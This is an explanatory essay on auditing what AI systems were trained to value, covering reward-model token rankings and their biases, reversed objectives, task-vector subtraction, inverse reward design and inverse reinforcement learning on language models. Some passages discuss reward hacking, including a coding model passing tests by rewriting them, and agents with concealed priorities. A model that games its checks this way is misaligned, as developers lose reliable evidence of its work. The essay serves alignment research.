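In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked at the bottom of the ranking without training anything. They took ten openly available reward models, nine of them from the top 20 on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Some were built on Google's Gemma 2 language model and the others on versions of Meta's Llama 3. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every possible one-token answer. A *token* is a unit of text that a model reads or writes, such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a piece of computer code. The Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens and the Llama models about 128,000.

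Two of the reward models came from the same developer, who had trained them on the same human comparisons.

| | Built on Gemma, 2 billion weights | Built on Llama, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" | "freedom", "life", "opportunity", "discovery" |
| Lowest scores | Words for violence and sexual crimes, slurs, profanities | Mostly fragments of programming code |

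The top answers are all plausible replies to the question and differ only in emphasis, but the bottom answers are fundamentally different from one another. Christian and colleagues suggest that the first model's training stressed avoiding harm and the second's stressed being helpful, which would explain why broken code scores so badly. They can't check this because developers document the training of these models poorly. An auditor who saw only the top answers would have had no reason to ask whether the models' training differed in this way.

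Both models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups. In the Llama-based model, a plural noun for gay people ranked second from last in the vocabulary. Christian and colleagues think such words appear disproportionately often in answers that labellers reject, such as abusive ones, so a reward model learns to penalise the words themselves. No developer would have stated this as an aim, and it would rarely show in ordinary use, because few people would expect a group's name in answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

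To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices from about 12,500 people, covering more than 7,000 items. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the visitors and 6,591st on average among the reward models. The models also placed "Universe", the visitors' first choice, at about 320th. Some disagreement is expected, because the visitors are not a representative sample and they saw pictures that the models did not.

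The models' rankings also differed from one another. Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, so if we ignore ties, two models would order a random pair of items the same way about 78 per cent of the time. The average between a model and the visitors was 0.29, or about 65 per cent. Five of the models ranked unconditional love first, but one ranked a sports bra first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

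Agreement with people was weakest at the bottom of the ranking, where τ was 0.08 among the lowest-rated 100 items, close to chance, compared with 0.19 among the highest-rated 100. Similarly, most single tokens scored low and close together, while a few good ones scored distinctly higher. This may not matter to developers, because reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards high scores. But an auditor who reverses the objective sees the part of the ranking that may be least reliable. The order of the last few items could reflect a rule the labellers followed, as in OpenAI's accident, or little more than chance.

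### Asking for the worst thing

Christian and colleagues also asked the reward models for the worst thing ever, which only partly reversed the ranking for the best thing. Some tokens scored well on one question and badly on the other, but many scored badly on both. A few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own.

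A token's score as the best thing, b, and its score as the worst thing, w, can be split into two parts. The first, (b − w)/2, measures how much better the token does as a good thing than as a bad one. The second, (b + w)/2, measures how acceptable it is as an answer to either question. A true reversal would change the sign of the first part and leave the second constant. Scores for different questions don't share a zero point, but shifting one set of scores moves every token equally, so the order of the tokens on each measure stays the same.

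The split affects how we read the low scores of identity groups. When Christian and colleagues searched for the lowest-scoring short answers, the name of one religious and ethnic group appeared both when the question asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst. A reward model that ranked the group as a bad thing should have scored its name highly as an answer to the second question. The model seems instead to treat the name as unacceptable in either answer. This is a different bias from the one the first question alone suggests, but it is still a bias, and Christian and colleagues warn that it could erase such groups from what language models write.

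The negative wording also changed which words the models distinguished most sharply. Christian and colleagues compared the scores with two published lists that rate words as positive or negative. When the question was about the best thing, nine of the ten models' scores varied more with the strength of positive words than with the strength of negative ones. When it was about the worst thing, the average pattern reversed, though only five of the ten models showed the reversed pattern. Developers ask labellers which answer is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suspect that this makes reward models less sensitive to harmful text, where sensitivity matters most for training to avoid harm.

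The number of possible answers grows too quickly with length for anyone to score all the longer ones. Three tokens from Gemma's vocabulary already allow about 17 quadrillion combinations. Christian and colleagues instead used an algorithm that starts from a string of text and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. Reversing the objective is useful here even to someone who can query any score, because it sets the direction of the search. For the small Gemma-based model, the lowest single token scored about −9.6 and the lowest long string about −17. That string was a jumble of code fragments, and similar jumbles scored almost as badly for the question about the worst thing. They resemble what OpenAI's bug would probably have produced without the second flip. An auditor who wants to know what a reward model penalises in ordinary language therefore has to restrict the search to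 text that stays close to it.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), the same group asked where the differences between models come from. They gave the ten reward models 27 positively worded questions and 27 negatively worded ones, and used the models' scores to rank words from two published lists that sort vocabulary by the values it expresses. For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about *communion*, such as "love" and "friends", higher. Both differences reversed for the negative questions, which suggests that the two groups of models really do score these values differently. The difference is relative, since even the Llama-based models' ten best answers included more communion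 words than agency words on average.

Words about care followed the same pattern, but words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not. The Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than the Gemma-based models did, both as good things and as bad things. In terms of the split above, the two groups differ in how acceptable these words are as answers, and perhaps also in how good they rate authority. An auditor who asked only about good things would have reported this as a difference in values.

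Christian and colleagues traced the difference between agency and communion back to the Llama and Gemma language models themselves, before anyone had trained a reward model on them. They treated one language model, π₂, as if it were a fine-tuned version of another, π₁. The reward that would turn the first into the second is then proportional to

log π₂(y | x) − log π₁(y | x)

plus a term that depends only on the question. Swapping the two models reverses the sign. The same calculation therefore gives both a reward and its reversal, and the lowest-scoring words are the ones that π₁ is likelier to write than π₂.

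The raw formula can give extreme scores to words that neither model would ever write, because tiny probabilities can produce huge differences in logarithms. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each difference by the average of the two probabilities. They tested this by fine-tuning a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and the weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. On the question about the greatest thing ever, the weighted score from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting mark, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models they compared.

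### Do a language model's best and worst choices agree?

An auditor can reverse a reward model's objective by negating its score. With a language model that only answers questions, the auditor usually has to ask for the worst option in words, and then check whether the best and worst answers come from one ranking. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) defines a small version of this test, called *negation invariance*. The tester asks a model whether one item is better than another, and separately whether it is worse, and the answers should be opposites.

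A model must pass this test for every pair to have a single ranking, but passing is not enough. It might consistently rank A above B, B above C and C above A, in which case a reversal could not identify a worst option. *Aligning with Logic* also measures how often models avoid such cycles, and reports that they tend to do so less well as the number of items grows. A single ranking is therefore least likely to exist for long lists, where the bottom of the ranking would be most informative.

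A search turned up no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that had language models pick the best and the worst from the same lists and then checked whether one ranking explained both. But several recent experiments suggest that such a test would often fail, because changes of wording alone can move a model's choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a voting problem in which each voter's interest conflicted with the group's. Each model saw two logically equivalent versions 20 times each, one emphasising the risk to the individual and the other emphasising cooperation. The models chose one of the options 4.3 per cent of the time in the first version and 68.8 per cent of the time in the second. An instruction to pick the worst option changes the wording as well as the objective, so an auditor can't tell which of the two caused a change in the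 answer.

Other rewordings have milder effects. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) gave eight models dilemmas between two values, each in five versions, at a setting that removes random variation. All five answers agreed in 57.4 to 69.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With only two options, at least three of the five answers must agree. The paper counts this minimum agreement as a sign of stable preferences, but it would occur whether or not preferences were stable. Better evidence for stability is that disagreements were most common when the two values were similar, such as security and concern for others' welfare. An agent with a single ranking would also waver most between options it values almost equally.

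Some of the inconsistency may arise because the model has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers at least 48.2 per cent of the time, and some always did. In a forced choice, such a model must still name a best and a worst option. If the two answers conflict, the auditor may report a hidden priority or a failed reversal when the model had no preference to reverse. Allowing neutral answers to both questions would help to separate these cases.

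A model may also have more than one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied cyclical choices in seven models across four tasks. They found that a mixture of several internally consistent rankings, plus some noise, often explained the choices better than the earlier approach of treating cycles as noise around one ranking. On this account, the model uses different rankings at different times.

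Reversed choices are harder to interpret when an agent may be switching between rankings. In the menu of A, F and G, a noisy time-saver takes G on 12 per cent of reversed trips. A perfect optimiser that uses the camera-averse ranking 12 per cent of the time and the stated one otherwise would do the same. Only the second agent has a hidden priority. The auditor could tell them apart with a menu that has a wider gap in minutes, because the noisy agent would make fewer mistakes while the other would keep switching rankings at the same rate.

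### Subtracting a fine-tuning change

An auditor with a language model's weights can try to reverse part of its training directly, without relying on how the model interprets an instruction. The usual tool is a *task vector*, the difference between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

Adding τ to the original weights reproduces the fine-tuned model. Subtracting τ instead moves the weights the same distance in the opposite direction, and researchers use this to weaken whatever the fine-tuning taught.

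Subtracting a task vector isolates what a particular round of training added, whereas reversing the reward flips everything the agent values. Suppose the route agent scores routes with two weights, one for time saved and one for cameras, and fine-tuning changed them from (1, 0) to (1, −5). The task vector is (0, −5), and subtracting it from the original weights gives (1, 5). The new agent still favors saving time but now also favors cameras. It would take G from the latest menu. It would also take the slow route with three cameras from the first menu, where reversing the reward couldn't separate the candidates. If fine-tuning had left the camera weight at zero, the subtraction wouldn't change that weight.

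The result of negation depends on which weights the auditor subtracts τ from. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) defines negation as θ_after − τ and proves, for a simplified network and under certain assumptions, that the negated network does worse on the task than the fine-tuned one. But θ_after − τ equals θ_before, so the result shows only that fine-tuning helped. To go past θ_before, the auditor has to subtract τ from it, as in the route example. That example is simpler than a neural network because its scores are weighted sums. A neural network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so a large subtraction may damage the network rather than reverse its objective.

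Subtraction normally requires two copies of the model, one from before the training in question and one from after. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a method meant to need only one. It starts with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity associated with a trait such as being good or evil, and converts it into a change to the weights. Subtracting that change should weaken the trait, which is not the same as producing its opposite. The method suits someone who already knows which trait to look for.

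Swapping the labels in the training data comes closer to a true reversal. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes a method called Preference Vectors, which trains one copy of a model on human comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, then subtracts one set of weights from the other. In the standard model of comparisons, the swap turns the reward difference r₁ − r₂ into r₂ − r₁, so perfect training on the swapped data would fit exactly −r, the negative of the original reward.

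If each copy also stays close to the original language model ρ, as GPT-2 did, the two copies are proportional to ρ exp(r/κ) and ρ exp(−r/κ). The difference between their log-probabilities is then 2r/κ plus a constant for each question, and ρ cancels out. In principle, the auditor could recover the same reward by comparing the first copy with ρ, since −r contains no information that r doesn't. The second copy adds fluent text from the bottom of the ranking, which an auditor can read without knowing in advance what to look for. However, the method's developers use it to control models, and training is never perfect enough to guarantee that the second copy learned the exact reverse of the first.

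An auditor also can't tell from the weights alone whether a behaviour has been reversed. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers wrote a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. The steered behaviour often weakened, but fine-tuning restored on average only 0.4 per cent of the edited direction to its earlier state, and no more than 2 per cent in any run. It changed the weights along that direction more than along random ones, but mostly in ways that didn't undo the edit. Across 20 runs, the researchers found no significant link between how far the weights recovered and how far the behaviour did. Twenty runs could easily miss a weak link, but the small recovery in the weights shows that an old behaviour can return while the edit meant to remove it is still almost entirely in place.

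## Inferring what a designer meant from the reward they wrote

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. Then the robot comes to lava. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally drives into it.

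Inverse reward design (IRD) treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she wanted. It is good evidence about dirt and grass, because a different reward would have changed how the robot drove on them, but it is no evidence about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, if Alice had wanted the robot to cut across the grass, she would probably have written a different reward. But wanting it to avoid lava gave her no reason to write a different one, since there was no lava on the ground she was thinking about.

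### A designer who is usually right

IRD models the designer as a Boltzmann-rational agent whose only action is to write a reward function. The designer writes a given proxy with probability

P(proxy | intended) ∝ exp(β × expected intended reward of the behaviour the proxy induces)

The behaviour here is what the agent would do with that proxy in the training environment, the setting the designer had in mind. As in IRL, the sign of the inferred reward depends on assuming that β is positive, which means that the designer tends to write rewards that lead to good results.

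Suppose the route agent's designer wrote the reward m, minutes saved. An auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the designer wanted m − 5c, which also penalises cameras. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the designer could have written or wanted only these two rewards, that β is 1, and that the designer expects the agent to optimise perfectly.

What we can infer from the written reward m depends on which routes the designer was considering. If they were thinking of routes A, B and C, both m and m − 5c would have sent the agent down route A. A designer who disliked cameras would have been as likely to write m as one who didn't, so the probability that the designer wanted to avoid cameras stays at 10 per cent. If they were thinking of routes D and E, m leads to D, which has two cameras, and m − 5c leads to E, which has none. A designer who wanted m would write it 98 per cent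 of the time. A designer who wanted m − 5c would write m only 0.25 per cent of the time, since by that standard D is worth 0 and E is worth 6. The probability that the designer wanted to avoid cameras therefore falls from 10 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

### Computing the posterior

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that every reward is a weighted sum of features. Write w for the weights of a possible intended reward, w̃ for the weights of the proxy, and f(w̃) for the average feature counts of an agent that follows the proxy in the training environment. The posterior is then

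P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(βw · f(w̃)) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior and Z(w) is the sum of exp(βw · f(w′)) over every proxy w′ that the designer could have written.

Dividing by Z(w) stops the calculation from favouring rewards that are high whatever the agent does. A designer who wanted m + 100 instead of m would value route D at 110 instead of 10, which multiplies the exponential by e¹⁰⁰. But adding 100 to every route doesn't affect which proxy to write. It also multiplies Z(w) by e¹⁰⁰, so the two factors cancel.

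In the route example, Z(w) has two terms. A designer who sets ten weights, each with ten possible values, can choose from ten billion proxies, and each proxy adds a term that requires working out how an agent with that proxy would behave. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many planning problems. An auditor can usually ignore the constant in Bayes' theorem because it is the same for every hypothesis, but Z(w) differs from one intended reward to the next. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, mixed up the two constants and suspected "substantial confusion" until the authors explained the difference.

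Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One draws a random sample of proxies w₁, w₂ and so on, and adds up their terms along with one more:

Ẑ(w) = exp(βw · f(w)) + Σ exp(βw · f(wᵢ))

The added term covers the case where the designer wrote exactly the reward they wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including it helped. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) suggests that this is because the largest term in a sum of exponentials tends to account for much of the total, and the added term is the largest because an agent that optimises w scores highest under w. The 2017 paper prints the added term as w · f(w), with no exponential. This must be a slip, since a path with a reward of −4 would then subtract 4 from a sum whose terms should all be positive. The thesis gives the formula as shown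 here. Planning for the sampled proxies has to be done only once, but each new candidate w needs its own plan.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the paths ξ in the training environment:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × [exp(w · f(w̃)) / Σ exp(w · f(ξ))]^β

The quantity in brackets is the probability that maximum-entropy IRL gives to a path with feature counts f(w̃), and raising it to the power β has the same effect as observing β such paths. So the robot works out how it would have behaved in training with Alice's proxy, then runs ordinary IRL as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The robot uses a larger β when it assumes Alice is better at writing rewards.

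### Why the lava weight keeps its prior

Neither approximation gives any information about the lava weight, because the amount of lava never varied in training. A path's reward includes the lava weight times the number of lava squares on the path, which is zero for every training path. The lava weight therefore drops out of exp(βw · f(w̃)) and every term of Z(w), so two intended rewards that differ only in their lava weight make Alice's proxy equally probable. Bayes' theorem then multiplies their prior probabilities by the same number. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior.

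The weight Alice's proxy gave to lava makes no difference, because the robot would have driven the same way in training whether she had written −100, 100 or nothing.

Suppose that each step reduces the reward by 1 and that the robot can reach the target in four steps, one of them across lava, or take a detour of eight steps. To decide which route to take, it draws the lava weights −10, 0 and 10 from the posterior.

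| Lava weight | Four steps, one on lava | Eight-step detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward crosses the lava, because −4 is better than −8. A robot that took Alice's proxy literally, with no weight on lava, would make the same comparison and also cross. Inferring a whole distribution therefore gains nothing here if the robot plans with the distribution's average. A robot that maximises the worst-case reward compares −14 with −8 and takes the detour.

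The detour adds four steps, so the worst-case planner takes it only if at least one sampled lava weight is below −4. If the samples had been −3, 0 and 3, the robot would have crossed the lava. The designer's proxy gave no information about lava, so the prior alone determines how low the samples go. The NIPS reviewer who had trouble with the constants also asked what to do about the prior, and that question matters most here.

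### Planning for the worst case

A worst-case planner can look for the worst reward in two ways. It can choose one sampled reward for the whole path, or it can choose the worst sample separately at each step:

- whole path: maximise over paths ξ the minimum over samples wᵢ of wᵢ · f(ξ)
- each step: maximise over paths ξ the sum over steps of the minimum over wᵢ of wᵢ · f(sₜ)

Suppose one sample gives lava −10 and ice 10, and another gives lava 10 and ice −10, where both terrains are unfamiliar. Ignoring the cost of steps, a path that crosses one square of each scores 0 under both samples, so the whole-path planner doesn't penalize it. The step-by-step planner scores it at −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version much more reliable in an initial comparison. They think this is because the whole-path version needs a single sample that gives every unfamiliar terrain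 a low reward, and a small set of samples may not contain one.

More samples also make the robot more cautious. For any one path, the worst of three samples lies on average at the 25th percentile of the possible scores, and the worst of 99 at the 1st.

Worst-case planning also depends on where the zero of the reward is set, whereas planning by averages does not. Suppose we score both routes in the table relative to the route across the lava. That route then scores 0 under every sample, while the detour scores 6, −4 and −14. The detour's worst case is now −14, so the same planner with the same samples drives into the lava.

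Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore choose a reference point and, under each sample, subtract its score from the score of every path. They tried the robot's starting state, the average feature counts from training, and a measure of the total reward available on the map. The training counts worked best, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training map. They also give the right answer in the example, since no training path crosses lava and subtracting their score lowers every score in the table by the same amount.

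### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a grid world modelled on Alice's problem. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that used IRD and worst-case planning, and measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

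In the side-effect version, the robot could recognise all four terrains (the target counts as one), but the training map had given it no evidence about how to value lava. A second version imitates *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a measurement that no longer tracks what it was supposed to measure. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In Hadfield-Menell's thesis, which describes the setup more clearly, the proxy used only the first sensor, and at test time that sensor read lava as the target while the other read it as grass. A robot that took the proxy literally would head for the lava. But a reward that put the same weights on the second sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so it is equally likely under IRD, and the worst-case planner heads for a square that both sensors identify as the target.

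In both versions, IRD reduced the number of runs that entered lava. Both are easy tests, though, because the robot has either a ready-made feature for the thing its designer forgot or a second sensor whose readings happen to differ from the first's.

The third version removed this help. The robot received 50 numbers from each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 readings from these three familiar terrains. This reward gave lava readings arbitrary scores. Many other linear rewards fitted the familiar terrains equally well but differed in how they scored lava. The worst-case planner avoided squares where the scores differed, and the results were close to those of the simpler versions.

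In the other condition, the researchers trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to its labels. All the methods did much worse. The classifier had to give lava one of the three familiar labels, and on most maps it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava square a target. IRD's inference was also harder, because the labels had already discarded much of what distinguished lava from the other terrain.

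A robot that never moved would have scored perfectly on this measure, so the results show that IRD makes a robot cautious but not that the robot stays useful. The researchers also chose their planner by comparing six combinations on the two simpler versions of the task before running the main experiment. No real designer took part, since the researchers drew the proxies for those two versions at random and set the rewards for the third themselves.

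### Where the assumptions fail

Worst-case planning treats everything unfamiliar as a threat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. In the table, suppose the unfamiliar square is worth 10. The robot takes the detour for −8 when it could have had 6, a loss of 14. If the square is lava worth −10, the detour saves only 6. Caution is better here only if bad surprises are more than about 2.3 times as likely as good ones of the same size, or if some bad surprises are too serious to risk.

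The intended reward also has to be among the rewards that the method considers. If the robot described terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wanted. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) gave simulated designers intended rewards that depended on combinations of features, but ran the inference as though the rewards were simple weighted sums. The method became confident in its answer but planned badly in new environments, so an auditor who checked only how narrow the posterior was would have been misled.

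The designer model also simplifies by treating a designer's mistakes as unsystematic, whereas real designers have blind spots. If Alice never thinks about noise, she may accept a loud robot in a training environment where a quieter one was available, and IRD will infer that she doesn't mind noise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list such biased errors as a problem for future work.

IRD also requires the auditor to know which environment the designer had in mind, as the two answers for the route agent showed. By contrast, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the intended reward, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. That assumption might better fit a designer who wrote a reward from general principles, without picturing where the agent would work. The auditor then couldn't use the environment to infer what the designer meant.

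### Asking the designer for more

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the posterior would be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer next, and later work has mostly taken that direction. Mindermann and colleagues note that a single proxy shows only which behaviour the designer thinks best in training. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight, but she penalises only price and stopovers, forgetting about overnight flights. The program picks the right flight from the training list, so she thinks the reward is finished. The program later buys an overnight flight.

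In their method, Active IRD, Alice chooses between two reward functions that she would never have written herself. An agent following one would pick a $6 overnight flight from the training list, and an agent following the other would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight on the list, but her choice of the second reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. With five candidate rewards and a designer who makes no mistakes, ordinary IRD can identify only the best of the five, while comparing them in pairs can reveal which of the 120 possible orderings is right. The method selects each question by estimating how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the intended reward, so a question scores zero if its answer is unpredictable only because Alice would be guessing.

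Mindermann and colleagues tested active IRD on choices among 100 flights and on navigation in a 10-by-10 grid, with 100 new test environments for each. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better plans than ordinary IRD. Well-chosen questions led to better plans still, and often recovered the intended reward completely. But the simulated designers answered according to the same formula that was used to interpret their answers, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with real people. Active IRD also can't reveal how the designer feels about lava if the training environment has none, because changing a reward's lava weight wouldn't change the behaviour it leads to there.

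Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, did test people. Instead of looking for one reward that works in several environments, their participants wrote a separate reward for each. The method then multiplies together the probabilities of all these proxies under each possible intended reward:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

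where M₁ to Mₙ are the environments. In one study, 30 people set rewards for a grid world with sliders. In another, 60 people did the same for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time than writing a joint one, and the results had 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments.

In the grid study, Ratner and colleagues also tested IRD on rewards written by people. Regret fell when they applied IRD to the joint rewards, although the separate rewards still did better. They planned with the average reward throughout, so the improvement did not depend on worst-case planning. But they showed participants the desired path and asked only for a reward that produced it, whereas a real designer first has to work out what the robot should do. The product formula also treats each proxy as independent evidence, so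 if a designer has the same blind spot in five environments, the method counts it five times.

Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. People found the separate method much easier when three or four of the five terrains were present, but the two methods performed about the same with only two terrains or all five.

None of this helps with a feature that appears in no environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot look for such features. After each proxy, the robot searches a library of environments for the one where the designer's next revision would be most informative, and asks the designer to write a reward that works there too. A robot unsure about lava would propose a map with a short cut across it. For the route agent, the equivalent is a trip like the one with routes D and E, where the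 fastest route has cameras.

He and Dragan tested this on a simplified driving task, in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. The method improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly, and it tended to propose situations where the current reward failed. But the robot can only propose situations from its library, and He and Dragan warn that unexpected failures remain possible if the car later meets conditions drastically different from those.

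### Unstated wishes and concealed priorities

Inverse reward design (IRD) and its successors can infer what a designer left unsaid, but they can't reveal what a trained agent conceals. IRD doesn't use the agent's choices as evidence, so its answer is the same whether or not the agent has learned an aversion to cameras. Asking the designer more questions wouldn't help, because the designer may not know about the aversion.

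If an auditor finds the aversion by other means, the posterior affects how they should respond. If the designer wrote m with routes D and E in mind, the agent is almost certainly doing something the designer didn't want. If the designer had only routes A, B and C in mind, there is still a 10 per cent chance that they wanted the agent to avoid cameras, so the auditor should ask the designer before calling the behaviour a fault.

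### Language models

A search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that applied IRD itself to a language model, although *The Alignment Auditor* and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) both cite it. Language models do have the problem that IRD addresses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that early in training, a high proxy score usually means a good answer. Later, according to the survey, the model moves towards kinds of answers for which the proxy is no longer reliable, and the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

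One likely obstacle is the compute needed to calculate Z(w). Someone would have to know how a language model would behave after training on each alternative reward, which could take a training run for each. Reward models also fit the designer model poorly, because nobody chose their weights by hand after watching what the system did.

This inference is a better fit for a check that a person wrote. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for passing a set of tests, and has only considered tasks on which the model can't edit the tests, so the number of edited tests is zero on all of them. As in the lava example, the written reward is then no evidence that the developer would accept a model that passes by rewriting the tests.

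Some recent methods keep the caution of IRD without inferring what the designer meant. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against the whole set of proxies that remain sufficiently correlated with the intended reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to rewards when both the models and the human judges are uncertain about them. The second method may miss the case of the edited tests if the models and the judges are all confident that passing the tests is good. IRD would flag that case, but only if someone had included test editing among the features.

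## Recovering what a language model was trained to do

Inverse reward design starts from a reward that somebody wrote down. People outside an AI company usually can't see the reward used to train a language model, but they may be able to get versions of the model from before and after a round of training. Most attempts to apply IRL to language models compare what the two versions write.

The auditor gives both versions the same prompt and collects an answer from each. The auditor then labels the later version's answer as preferred and fits a reward function that scores it above the other. These pairs look like the human comparisons that developers use to build a reward model, but the auditor assigns the labels solely by which version wrote each answer, and nobody has judged which answer is better.

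*Insights from the Inverse* (2025), by Jared Joselowitz and colleagues, was an early attempt to reconstruct the training goals of language models. According to *The Alignment Auditor*, a paper by some of the same researchers, the work uncovered inconsistencies in models' preferences. It estimated a reward but did not determine how many other rewards would explain the same answers.

### The reward as a ratio of probabilities

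Two versions of a model can reveal a reward because developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Write π₀ for the model before training, π for a candidate replacement, and κ for the weight of the penalty. For a prompt x, training looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y | x) [R(x, y) − κ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. To find the best π, define

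π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/κ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If we solve this for R and substitute it into the objective, the objective becomes κ log Z(x) minus κ times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. If training reached it, the finished model π_E is π*, and taking logarithms gives

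R(x, y) = κ log(π_E(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + κ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. So if training made one answer three times as likely and another half as likely, the first answer's reward is higher by κ log 6, or about 1.8κ. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship but omits the κ in front of the logarithms. This affects only the scale of the reward, which an outsider who doesn't know κ can't recover anyway.

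The formula gives the reward for which the finished model would have been the ideal policy. This may differ from the reward the developers used, because training rarely reaches the ideal policy.

### What both versions share

The ratio contains only what changed between the two versions, so a priority the model already had cancels out. Suppose κ is 1 and a language model recommends either route D, which saves 10 minutes and passes two cameras, or route E, which saves 6 minutes and passes none. The model might have learned to avoid cameras from drivers' complaints in its early training text, before developers fine-tuned it to save time. Or it might have had no preference between the routes until developers fine-tuned it on a reward of m − 5c.

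| When the model became camera-averse | Log-odds of D over E, before | Log-odds of D over E, after | Change | Reward used in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −10 | −6 | +4 | m |
| During fine-tuning | 0 | −6 | −6 | m − 5c |

The finished model is the same in both rows and recommends E more than 99.7 per cent of the time. An auditor who compares the two versions will correctly find that the fine-tuning in the top row rewarded saving time. The model is also averse to cameras, but an auditor could find this hidden priority only by studying the finished model directly or by comparing it with a still earlier version.

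### Estimating the ratio from samples

An auditor who can only collect answers doesn't know their probabilities. Beigi and colleagues get around this by mixing one answer from the finished model with K answers from the earlier one and training a network to pick out the finished model's answer. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a given answer came from the finished model is proportional to π_E(y | x) / π₀(y | x), which is proportional to exp(R(x, y)/κ) because Z(x) is the same for every answer in the mix and cancels. A network that gets these probabilities exactly right must therefore score each answer at R(x, y)/κ plus a constant for the prompt.

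With K = 1, the game has two answers, and the probability of picking the first follows the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to fit reward models to human comparisons.

### A distribution over rewards

*The Alignment Auditor* uses the two-answer version but, like Bayesian IRL, infers a distribution over rewards instead of a single one. It converts each answer o into a list of numbers φ(o) by averaging the language model's internal representation of the text. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, θ · φ(o). Each weight starts with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.

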